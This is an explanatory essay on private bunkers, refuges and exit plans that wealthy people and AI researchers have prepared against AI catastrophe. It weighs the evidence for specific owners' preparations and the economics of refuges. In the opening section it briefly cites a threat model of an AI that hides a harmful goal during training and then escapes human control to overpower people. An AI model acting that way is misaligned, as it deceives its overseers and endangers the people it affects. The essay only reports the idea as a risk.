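# Elite bunkers, private refuges and exit plans as protection against AI catastrophe

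## What is a private refuge, and what must it do to work?

A private refuge is a place, closed to the public, that a person or small group has prepared to live in during a disaster. It may be a remote farm with its own well, a fortified estate on an island, or a bunker (a reinforced shelter, usually underground). An exit plan is a broader term for any arrangement for leaving when trouble comes, such as a house abroad, a second passport or a waiting aircraft. Private citizens have prepared in these ways for nuclear war and economic collapse since the 1950s. More recently, some technology billionaires and heads of AI companies have made similar preparations, and a few have spoken of Mars as a backup for humanity.

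Much of the worry about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey of machine learning researchers that used a more demanding standard, under which machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cost matters for the labour market because an AI system that matches an accountant but costs more to run would not replace the accountant.

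An owner might want a refuge from AI for four reasons. One is mass unemployment. If AI systems took over bookkeeping, customer service and programming within three years, faster than the people who did that work could find other jobs, protests might turn violent. Another is a seizure of power, in which a government, company or faction uses AI to take control that law and rivals can no longer check. For example, a president who has lost an election might use automated surveillance and armed drones to stay in office without relying on officers who could refuse the order.

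Infrastructure collapse is a long failure of the electricity, fuel, communications, payment or supply systems that daily life depends on. A cyberattack carried out with AI is one possible cause. Curran and Cameron (2026) interviewed Jonathan Rawles, who co-founded a marketplace for remote and self-sufficient properties, for *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers* in November 2026, after technical outages and a halt to US flights that lasted more than four hours. Rawles pointed out that grocery stores, petrol stations and card readers have no fallback without the internet, so within days people could be unable to get or pay for essentials. Rawles has a commercial interest in selling such properties, and the halt to flights was much less severe than the collapse he describes, but shops and payment systems do depend on the internet.

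The last of the four is a hostile AI, a system that escapes human control and pursues aims that harm people, whether or not it intends the harm. In Shulman and Thornley's sketch of how this could happen, a powerful system with the wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response.

### From fallout shelters to luxury flats

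The modern private shelter descends from the fallout shelter, an enclosed space that shields people from radioactive dust after a nuclear explosion. The design suits a danger that fades, because occupants can leave after weeks or months, when radioactivity has decayed to a safer level. In September 1961 *Life* magazine printed a letter from President Kennedy advising Americans to use such shelters, and the federal government began a community shelter programme the same month. Sales of home shelters had grown since 1954, but the market had collapsed by 1963 after a public backlash. The federal government stopped funding shelters in the 1970s. Switzerland's public programme went much further, and by 2006 the country had shelter places for 114% of its population.

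Survivalism, a movement of people who prepare on their own for social breakdown, also grew out of fears other than nuclear war. From 1967 the American writer Harry Browne gave seminars on surviving a monetary collapse, where the architect Don Stephens advised the audience on building a remote retreat. Howard Ruff's *Famine and Survival in America* (1974) recommended stored food and precious metals at a time of high inflation. Around 1980, nuclear war again became the movement's main concern. The survivalists' lasting contribution was the idea that a refuge should be far from cities and from the hungry people who might flee them, whereas a fallout shelter could be built under a suburban lawn.

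Companies later sold both ideas as one product. Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) reports that the American firm Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC. By late 2012 a competitor, Vivos, had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places at about $50,000 each. The most expensive shelters have since become more comfortable. *Aukstā kara bunkurus pārvērš par grezniem "pastardienas" dzīvokļiem*, published by the Latvian news site nra.lv in July 2026, relays a BBC report that developers are turning Cold War bunkers into luxury "doomsday" flats. Evidence of demand tends to come from the trade itself. Rawles told Curran and Cameron of a "surge in interest" after the November outages but gave no figures. Vice President JD Vance, who has less of a stake in the trade, said that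 many friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food, and that he had answered no.

### Five conditions

A refuge saves its owner only if five things go right:

1. The disaster is survivable somewhere, and the refuge is in such a place.
2. The owner gets there in time.
3. The people inside, including guards, engineers and pilots, stay loyal.
4. Food, water, power and medicine last for the planned stay.
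5. The world outside is liveable again by the time they run out.

Call these S (survivable), A (arrival), L (loyalty), F (food and other supplies) and R (recovery outside). Given that the disaster has happened, the chance that the refuge works is

P(success) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(L | S, A) × P(F | S, A, L) × P(R | S, A, L, F)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(A | S) is the chance that the owner arrives, given that the disaster is one the refuge can withstand. Each term is the chance of meeting a condition once the earlier ones are met, so the formula holds even if the conditions affect one another, as they surely do. For example, a disaster that keeps the surface dangerous for years will also strain the refuge's supplies and make its staff more irritable.

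If each of the five chances were 0.8, an invented figure, the refuge's overall chance of working would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it would fail about two times in three. For an even chance overall, each condition would need a chance of about 0.87.

Because the chances multiply, spending on one condition does less good when another is weak. If all five chances are 0.8, making the supplies certain raises the total from 0.33 to 0.41. If the chance that the guards stay loyal is only 0.2, the same spending raises the total from about 0.08 to 0.10. Concrete, diesel and tinned food are easy to buy, but they mostly improve the fourth condition, so an owner who has bought a great deal of them may have changed the odds very little.

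Some of these problems have come up before. Beckstead notes a concern that, after a warning of incoming missiles, United States officials might not have had time to reach the bunkers built for them during the Cold War. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, cites Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat. Its crew suffered depression, factionalism and communication failures, even though they were volunteers living in peacetime with a functioning world outside.

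### Refuges for humanity's recovery

Most academic work on refuges is less concerned with an owner's safety than with whether a small, protected group could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe that killed or scattered nearly everyone else. Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defines a refuge as a place designed to survive a global catastrophe and help in the recovery. Building one makes a difference to recovery only if a global catastrophe occurs, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so without them.

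The third part of the bet weakens the case for refuges the most. Beckstead took the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed and sorted them by how much a refuge could help.

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| "Overkill" | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | Little, because the people inside would die too |
| "Underkill" | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Little, because enough people and resources survive elsewhere |
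| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Little, because the damage persists |
| Intense destruction with a few sole survivors | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | Much in principle, but such an event is very hard to bring about |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Perhaps isolation from people fighting over food |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemic or world war | Perhaps a group that can still coordinate |

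Beckstead spends the most effort on the fourth row, where advocates of refuges had placed some of their hopes. A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. There is no public record of anyone building one, and early analysis suggested that the radioactive material would not spread evenly enough to kill everybody. To kill everyone, a pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples who know how to live without modern technology. Those peoples are already a refuge of sorts, as are nuclear submarines, whose crews of over 100 can stay submerged for more than 90 days, and the shelters that governments and private buyers now own.

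In a food crisis or a social collapse, many people outside a refuge would survive, along with most of the world's farms, houses and grain stores. The refuge would hold only a tiny share of the remaining people, food and skills. It might still help by having all three in one place, in a group that can act together, which Beckstead considers the most promising argument for refuges. Even so, Beckstead conjectures, without making the case in detail, that work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

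The table omits political disasters because Beckstead's paper does. The paper excludes the rise of a totalitarian regime partly because "catastrophe" is not the natural word for it and partly because refuges would be of limited use against it.

Later writers have reduced this to a rule. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, write that Jebari and Beckstead both concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to be useful. That describes Beckstead's view, if one allows for the food crises and social collapses in between, but Jebari's 2014 paper argues in favour of refuges. Turchin and Green themselves think even one extra percentage point of survival is worth considering.

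Jebari's case for an underground refuge rests on "black swan" extinction events, meaning disasters that nobody has foreseen. When engineers cannot predict how a system will fail, they add independent safety barriers, each able to stop the failure on its own. The refuge would be such a barrier for the human species. About 150 people would live in it at any time, mostly aged 18 to 40, drafted at random as for jury service and replaced every year or so. Because the refuge would always be occupied, nobody would have to reach it in time, and quarantine on entry would keep out a disease that spreads before symptoms appear. Indoor farms and a small nuclear reactor would support the occupants for decades. Jebari compares the cost to that of a $2 billion missile submarine and allows that the refuge might cost ten times as much, which is still far below a rough estimate of $700 billion for a Moon colony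 of 80 people.

Beckstead answers that refuges would probably fail against unknown disasters for the same reasons they fail against known ones. Most would kill everyone, leave plenty of survivors, or do their damage through hunger and social collapse. This is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from a list of known dangers. Jebari's point is that such lists are incomplete, and neither argument produces a numerical estimate.

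Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are more favourable, arguing in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that well-designed isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many global catastrophes. Their criteria include secrecy, self-sufficiency, continuous occupation, easy access for people still outside, a way to monitor the outside world, and enough people to repopulate it. Their "gold standard" is surface-independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. An underground refuge overheats unless it can shed waste heat into rock, groundwater or ice. Stockpiled food also takes up much of the space, so they consider making food by chemical synthesis.

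Baum and colleagues disagree with Beckstead less than their verdicts suggest, because a well-designed refuge could work and still not be needed. Baum and colleagues mainly examine whether a refuge could be made to work, while Beckstead mainly examines whether humanity would need one, given everything else that would survive.

Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams later found that China and Western Australia served as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, and that a refuge may not need to be geographically isolated (Society for Risk Analysis, *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?*, 2022). This is good evidence that a large population can keep a disease out, but weak evidence that private refuges would work, since both places had governments, hospitals and working economies.

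### Saving a remnant and saving an owner

Shulman and Thornley count refuges among goods that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. In a serious catastrophe, refuges would save at most a small portion of the present population. But a fairly small group of survivors, whoever they were, could set humanity back on course, and that may justify the cost for anyone who cares about future generations.

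To an owner, of course, it matters a great deal, and the arithmetic changes with it. Take ten refuges, each with the 0.33 chance from the illustration, and suppose that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%. Humanity needs only one success out of ten. Each owner needs a particular one, and still has a chance of 33%. (Independence is a generous assumption. A hostile AI able to find one bunker could probably find the other nine.)

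Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* divides the path to extinction into three phases, with a defence at each. Humanity can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some people survive. A disaster has to get past all three defences to end the species, so every added layer helps. The owner of a private refuge, by contrast, needs all five conditions to hold, and each one is another way for the plan to fail.

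The two aims also call for different kinds of refuge. Jebari's refuge has no owner. Its occupants are chosen by lottery, a founder aged 55 would be too old for the usual intake, and one suggestion is that a simple majority of those inside should decide when to open the door. The refuge could still work if the person who paid for it died before reaching it, so two of the five conditions for a private refuge, arrival and loyalty to one individual, do not apply.

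Beckstead's doubts therefore apply only partly to private owners. A disaster that kills everyone in a refuge (overkill) kills the owner too, but a refuge can still save its owner in a disaster that doesn't threaten civilisation (underkill). In 2017 the British businessman Richard Branson sat out Hurricane Irma in a concrete wine cellar on a private island, which Turchin and Green mention as a point in favour of island bunkers. The cellar contributed nothing to humanity's survival, but it worked for Branson because the danger was survivable, he was already there, and the storm passed long before supplies or loyalty could become a problem.

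## Who has prepared what, and how good is the evidence?

Few owners let reporters inspect their private refuges, so claims about them vary widely in quality. Public records, such as planning documents and building permits, are the best evidence of a structure's existence and size, but they are a poor guide to why the owner wants it. The best evidence of motive is what the owner has told a journalist on the record, although owners may have reasons to play a refuge down. Named witnesses are also useful. Anonymous sources are harder to check, and people who sell shelters profit when the public believes that billionaires are buying them. Some widely repeated stories have no traceable source.

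### Zuckerberg's shelter and basements

The most closely documented example is Koolau Ranch, Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Work there reportedly began in 2014, according to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* (October 2025). *Wired* obtained the planning documents and published details in 2023. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) lists the main ones: more than a dozen buildings with at least 30 bedrooms, two mansions with 57,000 square feet of floor space, 11 treehouses, and an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres) with its own energy and food supplies. The shelter has a metal door filled with concrete. *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (摩登AI, 2026), a Chinese article that also draws on *Wired*, adds a passage to the house and an escape exit.

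These documents are strong evidence that Zuckerberg planned a reinforced room suited to a long stay, but weaker evidence of what the room contains today, because plans change and owners can stock food without a permit.

Even the size is somewhat uncertain. Mother Jones (2026) gives 4,500 square feet, but Ron Hubbard, whose Texas company Atlas Survival Shelters sells bunkers, estimates about 2,000 square feet and a cost of at most $2 million. Hubbard has direct knowledge because he worked on the design for a five-figure fee. Baxter's *Apocalypse now?* quotes his estimates and his statement that the construction plans use the term "storm shelter". Hubbard ignored a six-year-old non-disclosure agreement to "set the record straight". But the design may have grown in those six years, and his company gains from the publicity, so the planning documents deserve more weight on size.

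Hubbard's cost figure is the only one from somebody who worked on the shelter, and it implies a far lower cost than most headlines give. The usual figure of $270 million covers the whole estate, including the land, according to 摩登AI. Zuckerberg has since bought more land. Antipov (2026), in *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам*, puts the holding at over 930 hectares (about 2,300 acres), the total cost at more than $300 million and the eventual capacity at over 100 people. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality*, from May 2025, correctly gives $270 million as an estimate for the compound, but later applies the figure to the shelter when it refers to "spending $270m on a bunker in Hawaii". At Hubbard's implied price of $1,000 a square foot, even a 5,000-square-foot shelter would cost $5 million, or less than 2% of the $270 million.

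Zuckerberg denies that his underground room is a doomsday bunker. When Bloomberg asked him in 2024, he said "no" and described the space as "just like a little shelter, it's like a basement". The dispute is partly about words, since a large underground room with a concrete-filled door, food and power would protect a family from a hurricane, an armed intruder or some weeks of unrest, whatever its owner calls it. The secrecy around the site has encouraged more sinister interpretations. A six-foot wall hides it from the road, and workers signed non-disclosure agreements. Stacy writes that they could lose their jobs for casually mentioning the project on social media. But a very famous person might take the same precautions with an ordinary house, and RTÉ points out that billionaires are targets for kidnappers and criminals every day.

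The evidence for a refuge in Palo Alto, California, is much weaker. Zuckerberg has bought 11 properties in the Crescent Park neighbourhood for a reported $110 million, and the BBC describes an apparent addition of 7,000 square feet of underground space. The building permits refer to basements, though *The New York Times* reported that some neighbours call the space a bunker or a "billionaire's bat cave". It is larger than the Kauai shelter, but its size does not make it a refuge, and a house in a busy suburb lacks the distance from other people that survivalists value most.

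### Altman's supplies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is unusual in having described his own preparations. In 2016 he told Tad Friend of *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli military and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. He also had "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Nobody has independently checked the list, but his own statement is fairly good evidence of what he owned that year. Altman also said that he and his friends talked about the release of a lethal synthetic virus, an AI that attacks people, and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

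Later accounts have changed the date and purpose of Altman's 2016 list. Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* quotes it accurately but introduces it as something Altman can turn to "in the event of AI-inflicted armageddon", although AI was only one of the three dangers he had named. The opening summary of РБК's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), a Russian report on a *Der Spiegel* article, describes Altman in the present tense as stocking up on weapons, gold and medicines, but the list was ten years old by then.

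In July 2025, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker. He said he had been thinking about building a proper one because people were dropping bombs again, not because of AI. In 2023 he had said that no such preparation would help if AGI went wrong. In an October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*, as summarised by Antipov, Altman confirmed that his ranch could run without outside utilities. He accepted that he had a survivalist outlook, which he attributed partly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but denied having a bunker with an arsenal on its walls.

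A remote ranch also has ordinary uses. Munis (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine* that Altman unwinds at weekends on a ranch with no mobile phone service. Most people would call that a country house, but it would also be a good place to wait out a pandemic.

Ynetnews' *Silicon Valley billionaires prepare for doomsday with secret bunkers and luxury compounds* says Altman has "a hidden underground shelter", which is more than he has said himself. The story could have come from his reinforced basements, but "hidden" is an embellishment. Whether the basements count as a shelter depends on their equipment, which nobody has described publicly.

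### Other owners

Public records also support reports that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, owns homes abroad. Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, bought woodland on an island and equipped it with generators, solar panels and ammunition. The evidence for this is good because he described it to *The New Yorker* himself, but he is not a billionaire and the purchase dates from 2016.

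A newer project in Argentina covers about 34 times the area of Zuckerberg's land on Kauai. In December 2023 the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky and five investors bought the 32,000-hectare site in the foothills of the Andes. Antipov, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that it had housing, geodesic domes and solar power stations by August 2026. A site with six backers is harder to keep secret than a family's basement, which may be one reason so much is known about it.

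Some people inside the AI industry have made plans on a smaller scale. Rob Price of *Business Insider* interviewed an AI researcher at a small safety laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area who asked to be called "Henry". *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) republished the interview in Chinese. Henry puts the chance that AI will threaten human survival within a few years at about 50%. He thinks one route could be a deadly germ that an advanced AI creates or helps someone create, and he has designed his refuge for that danger.

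Henry starts with a ready-made grow tent and stacks several professional-grade air filters in front of the intake. A fan pushes the filtered air in, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks outward through any gap and germs don't drift in. The rest of the space holds food and water. Henry estimated the total at under $10,000, including food for three years, and later turned to buying land in California for a more permanent structure. The pseudonym makes his story hard to check, but he told it directly to a named reporter, and a cheap tent gave him little to boast about.

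The evidence about people at the leading AI companies is less direct. According to 摩登AI, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some early Anthropic employees were considering buying land in remote parts of the United States in case AI goes wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. Fortune's source was Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which relies on people who were present. Neither report is evidence that anyone has prepared a refuge.

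### Stories without a good source

Elon Musk appears on most lists of billionaires with bunkers, but the evidence that he has one is poor. RTÉ acknowledged that there were no specific details about any Musk bunker and added that "you would presume he would have access to one". Ynetnews names a "massive compound in Texas". Musk's best-known base there is Starbase, the town around the SpaceX launch site, which became a municipality in May 2025 after a vote of 212 to 6. Most of the voters had ties to SpaceX. Antipov, who otherwise readily sees preparation for disaster, states that there is no confirmation that Musk created the town to survive a global catastrophe. A rocket company has other reasons to want a friendly local government. Musk's stated plan for humanity's survival is a settlement on Mars.

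The Ynetnews list describes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as the owner of "several fortified estates". Many very rich people have walls, cameras and guards at home, so the phrase could apply to nearly any of them, and guards alone do not make a house a refuge.

In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes a private meeting with five very rich men who wanted to know whether Alaska or New Zealand would be safer after "the event", their term for an unspecified collapse. RTÉ and Baxter both retell the story. Rushkoff is a named first-hand witness, so his account is decent evidence that some wealthy people think this way. But he does not name the five men, so nobody can tell what they own or whether they are already on other lists, and adding them to the known owners could count someone twice.

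The documented cases are probably an undercount because of secrecy. *Wired* was able to use Hawaii's planning records, and Altman has talked openly. An owner who quietly refits an old farmhouse and gives no interviews would not appear in any of these accounts. There may be many such people, but the rumours about Musk and Bezos don't help us estimate how many.

### Hoffman's guess and its afterlife

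The most quoted figure on how common refuges are comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Evan Osnos asked him for *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (*The New Yorker*, January 2017) what share of Silicon Valley billionaires had acquired some "apocalypse insurance", in the form of a hideaway in the United States or abroad. Hoffman guessed "fifty-plus percent". He compared the decision to buying a holiday home, which an owner might also regard as a "safety blanket for this thing that scares me".

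Hoffman's guess has some value as evidence because he knew many of these people. He told Osnos that saying you were buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink, wink", after which somebody might recommend a broker of old missile silos. But he did not conduct a survey or name the owners, and his friends may have been more anxious than other billionaires.

The definition of apocalypse insurance is also very loose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 billionaires own a remote house, 50 of those find it reassuring to have somewhere to go, and five have put a reinforced shelter under it. The share with apocalypse insurance is then 80%, 50% or 5%, depending on what one counts. Hoffman's comparison with holiday homes suggests that he meant something like the second group, but readers who see "bunker" in the headline will think of the third.

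Later accounts tended to drop the figure's qualifications. In October 2025 the BBC reported Hoffman as claiming that "about half of the super-wealthy" had such insurance, although his guess covered only one region's billionaires. In September 2026 Stacy quoted the original wording but used it to support the claim that bunker-building is a "documented, global, accelerating industry". A single estimate from 2017 cannot show acceleration. The following month, 摩登AI was more careful and limited the claim to billionaires Hoffman knew.

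*Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса* (Петров, 2026), a short December item on the Russian news site Vesti, repeats a report in the German newspaper *Bild* that, by "some estimates", every second Silicon Valley billionaire has already bought apocalypse insurance. The item does not say who made this guess or that it was almost ten years old. Because the guess predates both COVID-19 and ChatGPT, it cannot be evidence that recent progress in AI has led billionaires to build bunkers.

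### What was new in late 2026?

The *Der Spiegel* article and the *Bild* story, published about ten days later, used mostly old examples, although together they gave the impression of a new wave of preparation. According to Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), *Der Spiegel* covered Zuckerberg's ranch, Altman's list from 2016, Thiel's foreign properties and Starbase. *Wired* had described the shelter on the ranch three years earlier, and Starbase had been a town for 18 months.

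The more recent material in *Der Spiegel* was about AI developers, which have been simulating a cyberattack that takes down the financial system, the internet, power stations and water supplies at the same time. This had also appeared elsewhere, as Antipov links to a 9 October Axios report on the exercises. In Antipov's account, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers discuss who would bear responsibility, how to deal with Congress, and what to do if people demand a halt to the most powerful models. Some in the industry think a major incident could happen within six to twelve months. OpenAI stresses that preparing for an emergency does not mean regarding it as inevitable.

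These exercises are good evidence that AI companies take infrastructure collapse seriously. They provide very little evidence about private refuges, because a company that rehearses its response to an attack is planning to stay and deal with it, as a bank or hospital would.

*Bild* added less. In Петров's summary, the Kauai estate costs about $300 million and Altman has stores of gold, antibiotics, water, batteries, gas masks and weapons, which repeats the 2016 list. The more recent part is the view of Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, that AI could make chemical, biological and autonomous weapons easier to obtain and threatens critical infrastructure. Metreweli is well placed to judge, and this view is a reason to worry about AI, but it does not describe what billionaires have built.

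The new facts about individuals in 2026 came mainly from other publications: *Vanity Fair* on Altman's ranch, the *Financial Times* on Varsavsky's, and *The Wall Street Journal* on the early Anthropic employees. They add up to one confirmed off-grid ranch, one large shared estate whose investors bought the land in 2023, and some people thinking about buying land. That is much less documented building than the number of headlines would lead a reader to expect.

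### What the sellers claim

Hubbard, the Texas shelter seller, told Baxter that he had built thousands of bunkers, that business had boomed since 2020, and that his factory was full, with 50 bunkers under construction and a waiting list. He also said that bunkers were "becoming very common worldwide among the world's elite". These are sales claims, and mentioning a waiting list encourages customers to order quickly. Hubbard also advertises on hundreds of billboards and to more than two million YouTube followers.

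Some of Hubbard's other remarks suggest that the AI elite is not rushing to buy bunkers. He said that 99% of his clients were strong Christians and that he rarely sold to anyone on the political left. He counts tech billionaires among his main customers, but says that many of the wealthiest spend no more than half a million dollars on a bunker, often because they want one at each of their homes. He also makes $20,000 shelters that are popular in Israel, and he expected to supply hundreds of cheap ones to Ukraine if the war there continued. Part of any boom may therefore come from people who need shelter from bombs, for reasons unrelated to AI.

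Sellers may not know who their customers are. Jon and Eva Harris run Fortified Estates, which installs armoured rooms in private houses, and some of their orders come through middlemen who do not reveal the client. The Harrises told Baxter that their customers mostly want somewhere to hide during a coordinated burglary. A panic room of this sort protects people until the police arrive, so it should not be counted as preparation for the end of civilisation.

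Prices are easier to establish than sales. A flat in a converted missile silo in Kansas costs $3 million, according to Baxter. RTÉ reports that the Swiss firm Oppidum charges from about $10 million to $100 million to fit out a custom bunker, while membership of Fortitude Ranch, a shared compound in West Virginia, costs between $2,000 and $20,000. The start-up Fonix sells a ready-made shelter against germs for $39,000 and has taken pre-orders. Pre-orders show that a company has found some buyers, but neither they nor prices show how many bunkers have been built.

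RTÉ also reports a finding from FEMA, the US disaster agency, that 20 million Americans class themselves as preppers. This is better evidence than a factory's waiting list, because FEMA is a public body with nothing to sell. However, the figure covers anyone who has made specific preparations for a disaster, which RTÉ sensibly notes is often just common sense in a country with hurricanes, wildfires and earthquakes.

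### How often is AI the reason?

The table lists the motives that owners and would-be owners have given, or that people close to them have reported. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from public records or the person's own statements on the record, "fair" if it comes from witnesses or a pseudonymous interview with a named reporter, and "weak" if it is second-hand or anonymous. The grades apply only to the evidence for the preparations, since motives are harder to verify.

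| Person | Preparation | Evidence | Stated motives | Is AI among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Reinforced shelter on Kauai | Strong | "A little shelter"; denies that it is for doomsday | No |
| Zuckerberg | Basements in Palo Alto | Strong | No disaster motive | No |
| Altman | Supplies, reinforced basements, off-grid ranch | Strong | Virus, nuclear war and AI (2016); bombing (2025); COVID-19 (2026) | One of three in 2016; not the reason in 2025 |
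| Thiel | Foreign homes | Strong | Natural disaster or political breakdown, according to RTÉ | No |
| García Martínez | Supplies on an island | Strong | Political division; unrest as automation destroys jobs | Yes, through unemployment |
| "Henry" | Filtered tent with food | Fair | A germ made with AI's help | Yes |
| Sutskever | Proposal for a company bunker | Fair | Governments' desire to get hold of AGI | Yes |
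| Early Anthropic employees | Considering remote land | Weak | AI going wrong | Yes |

AI is therefore a common motive in this small group, but rarely among the people with the most extensive preparations. Of the three billionaires, only Altman has named AI, as one fear among several. AI is the main motive for Henry, Sutskever and the Anthropic employees, but of these only Henry is known to have done more than talk. No owner in the table mentions tax. Any rich person could plausibly want walls and secrecy at home for privacy and personal security, whether or not they also expect a catastrophe.

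Timing explains some of the pattern, since Zuckerberg began his Kauai project around 2014 and García Martínez bought his island land in 2016, years before chatbots made AI an everyday topic. Money explains some of it too, because a billionaire can buy an estate without any particular reason, while a researcher at a small laboratory can afford a tent. The heads of AI companies may also fear their own products more than they admit when they talk about their houses. This is hard to rule out, but Altman spoke freely about an attacking AI in 2016, and leaders of AI companies often discuss such dangers in public.

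The tech billionaires whom Rushkoff meets have become more interested in AI. He told Baxter that over the past year many of those who built large bunkers had moved on to hoping they could upload their minds to computers. If he is right, some of them now see AI, instead of a bunker, as their means of escape.

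## Would wealth and guards protect owners from mass unemployment and unrest?

Antonio García Martínez is unusual among the refuge owners who have explained their reasons because he named job losses. He expected unrest as automation destroyed work, a danger that has not yet arrived. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

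If AI put a quarter of American workers out of a job within three years, the damage could reach rich people through their investments, taxes, new laws or violence, and walls and guards would help only against the violence.

### From lost wages to lost fortunes

People who lose their wages spend less. Shops, airlines and carmakers then earn less, and their share prices fall. Tenants miss the rent and borrowers default, which hurts landlords and banks. Somebody whose fortune is in shopping centres could lose most of it even if there were no unrest, and a bunker would not prevent that loss.

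The owners of AI systems might gain instead. In an economy that produces 100 units of income a year, workers might receive 60 and the owners of capital (shares, buildings, machines and software) 40. If AI let firms produce the same output while paying only 30 in wages, the owners' income would rise to 70, a gain of 75%. Weak demand would probably reduce total output as well, but the owners would still earn more than before until output had fallen by about 43%, to 57 units, when their 70% share would be worth about 40.

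These numbers are invented, and they describe owners as a group. Some individual owners, such as the landlord of an empty shopping centre, would still lose. Even AI companies might not gain much if several of them sold equally good systems, because competition would lower prices and pass most of the benefit to their customers, or to whoever owned the chips, the power stations and the land. Still, a billionaire who fears that AI will cause mass unemployment can insure against it more effectively by buying a broad mix of AI-related shares than by building a bunker. Many founders of AI companies are already insured in this way.

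If a few people gained a lot during widespread hardship, their gains would be an obvious thing to tax. In the example, a new tax of 43% on the owners' income would raise 30 units, which is what the workers lost, and leave the owners with the 40 they had at the start. Musk has claimed that superintelligent AI could bring a "universal high income", as the BBC reported, and judging by this arithmetic, some version of that seems affordable. But voters might not support the tax, and owners might not pay it. If owners resisted, a desperate government might go further and seize their assets. Shares are entries in a register, so the state can take them even while their owner is safe in a bunker. Confiscation by a state is also harder to escape than a mob, because the state controls the courts and the airports.

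Angry voters could also hurt AI owners without taking their money directly. A legislature might ban AI from certain occupations, refuse permits for data centres or break up the largest companies. Security guards could not prevent such laws, which would do the most harm to the people who stood to gain the most from automation.

The Great Depression is a rough guide to how these dangers compare. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Riots and farm protests broke out, but rich families lost far more to the stock market crash and higher taxes than to unrest. Stocks fell by almost 90% from their 1929 peak, and Congress raised the top rate of income tax from 25% to 63% in 1932, and to 79% later in the decade. The comparison is limited because workers in 1933 could hope to get their jobs back, and could then strike because the economy needed them. People whom AI had permanently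 replaced would have less hope and less bargaining power, so more of them might turn to violence.

Walls help against violence because an attacker has to reach a particular place. A gate and a few guards can stop a burglar or a lone attacker. The Harrises, who sell panic rooms, told Baxter that their clients often live in expensive homes close to low-income housing, in cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. For these people, a well-built room at home is probably more useful than a bunker on a distant island. Business property is harder to protect, because a company with data centres in 20 states, or driverless cars parked on public streets, cannot wall off everything it owns.

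### What companies spend on guards

Company filings give the best public evidence of what this protection costs, because listed American companies must disclose executive perks worth more than $10,000. Meta spends far more than its peers. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the company paid about $8.5 million in 2025 to protect Zuckerberg at his homes and on personal trips, and gave him another $14 million as an allowance for his and his family's security. Private flights cost another $2.5 million. He may spend the allowance on improvements to his homes as well as on staff and equipment, so a corporate security budget can also help pay for a private refuge.

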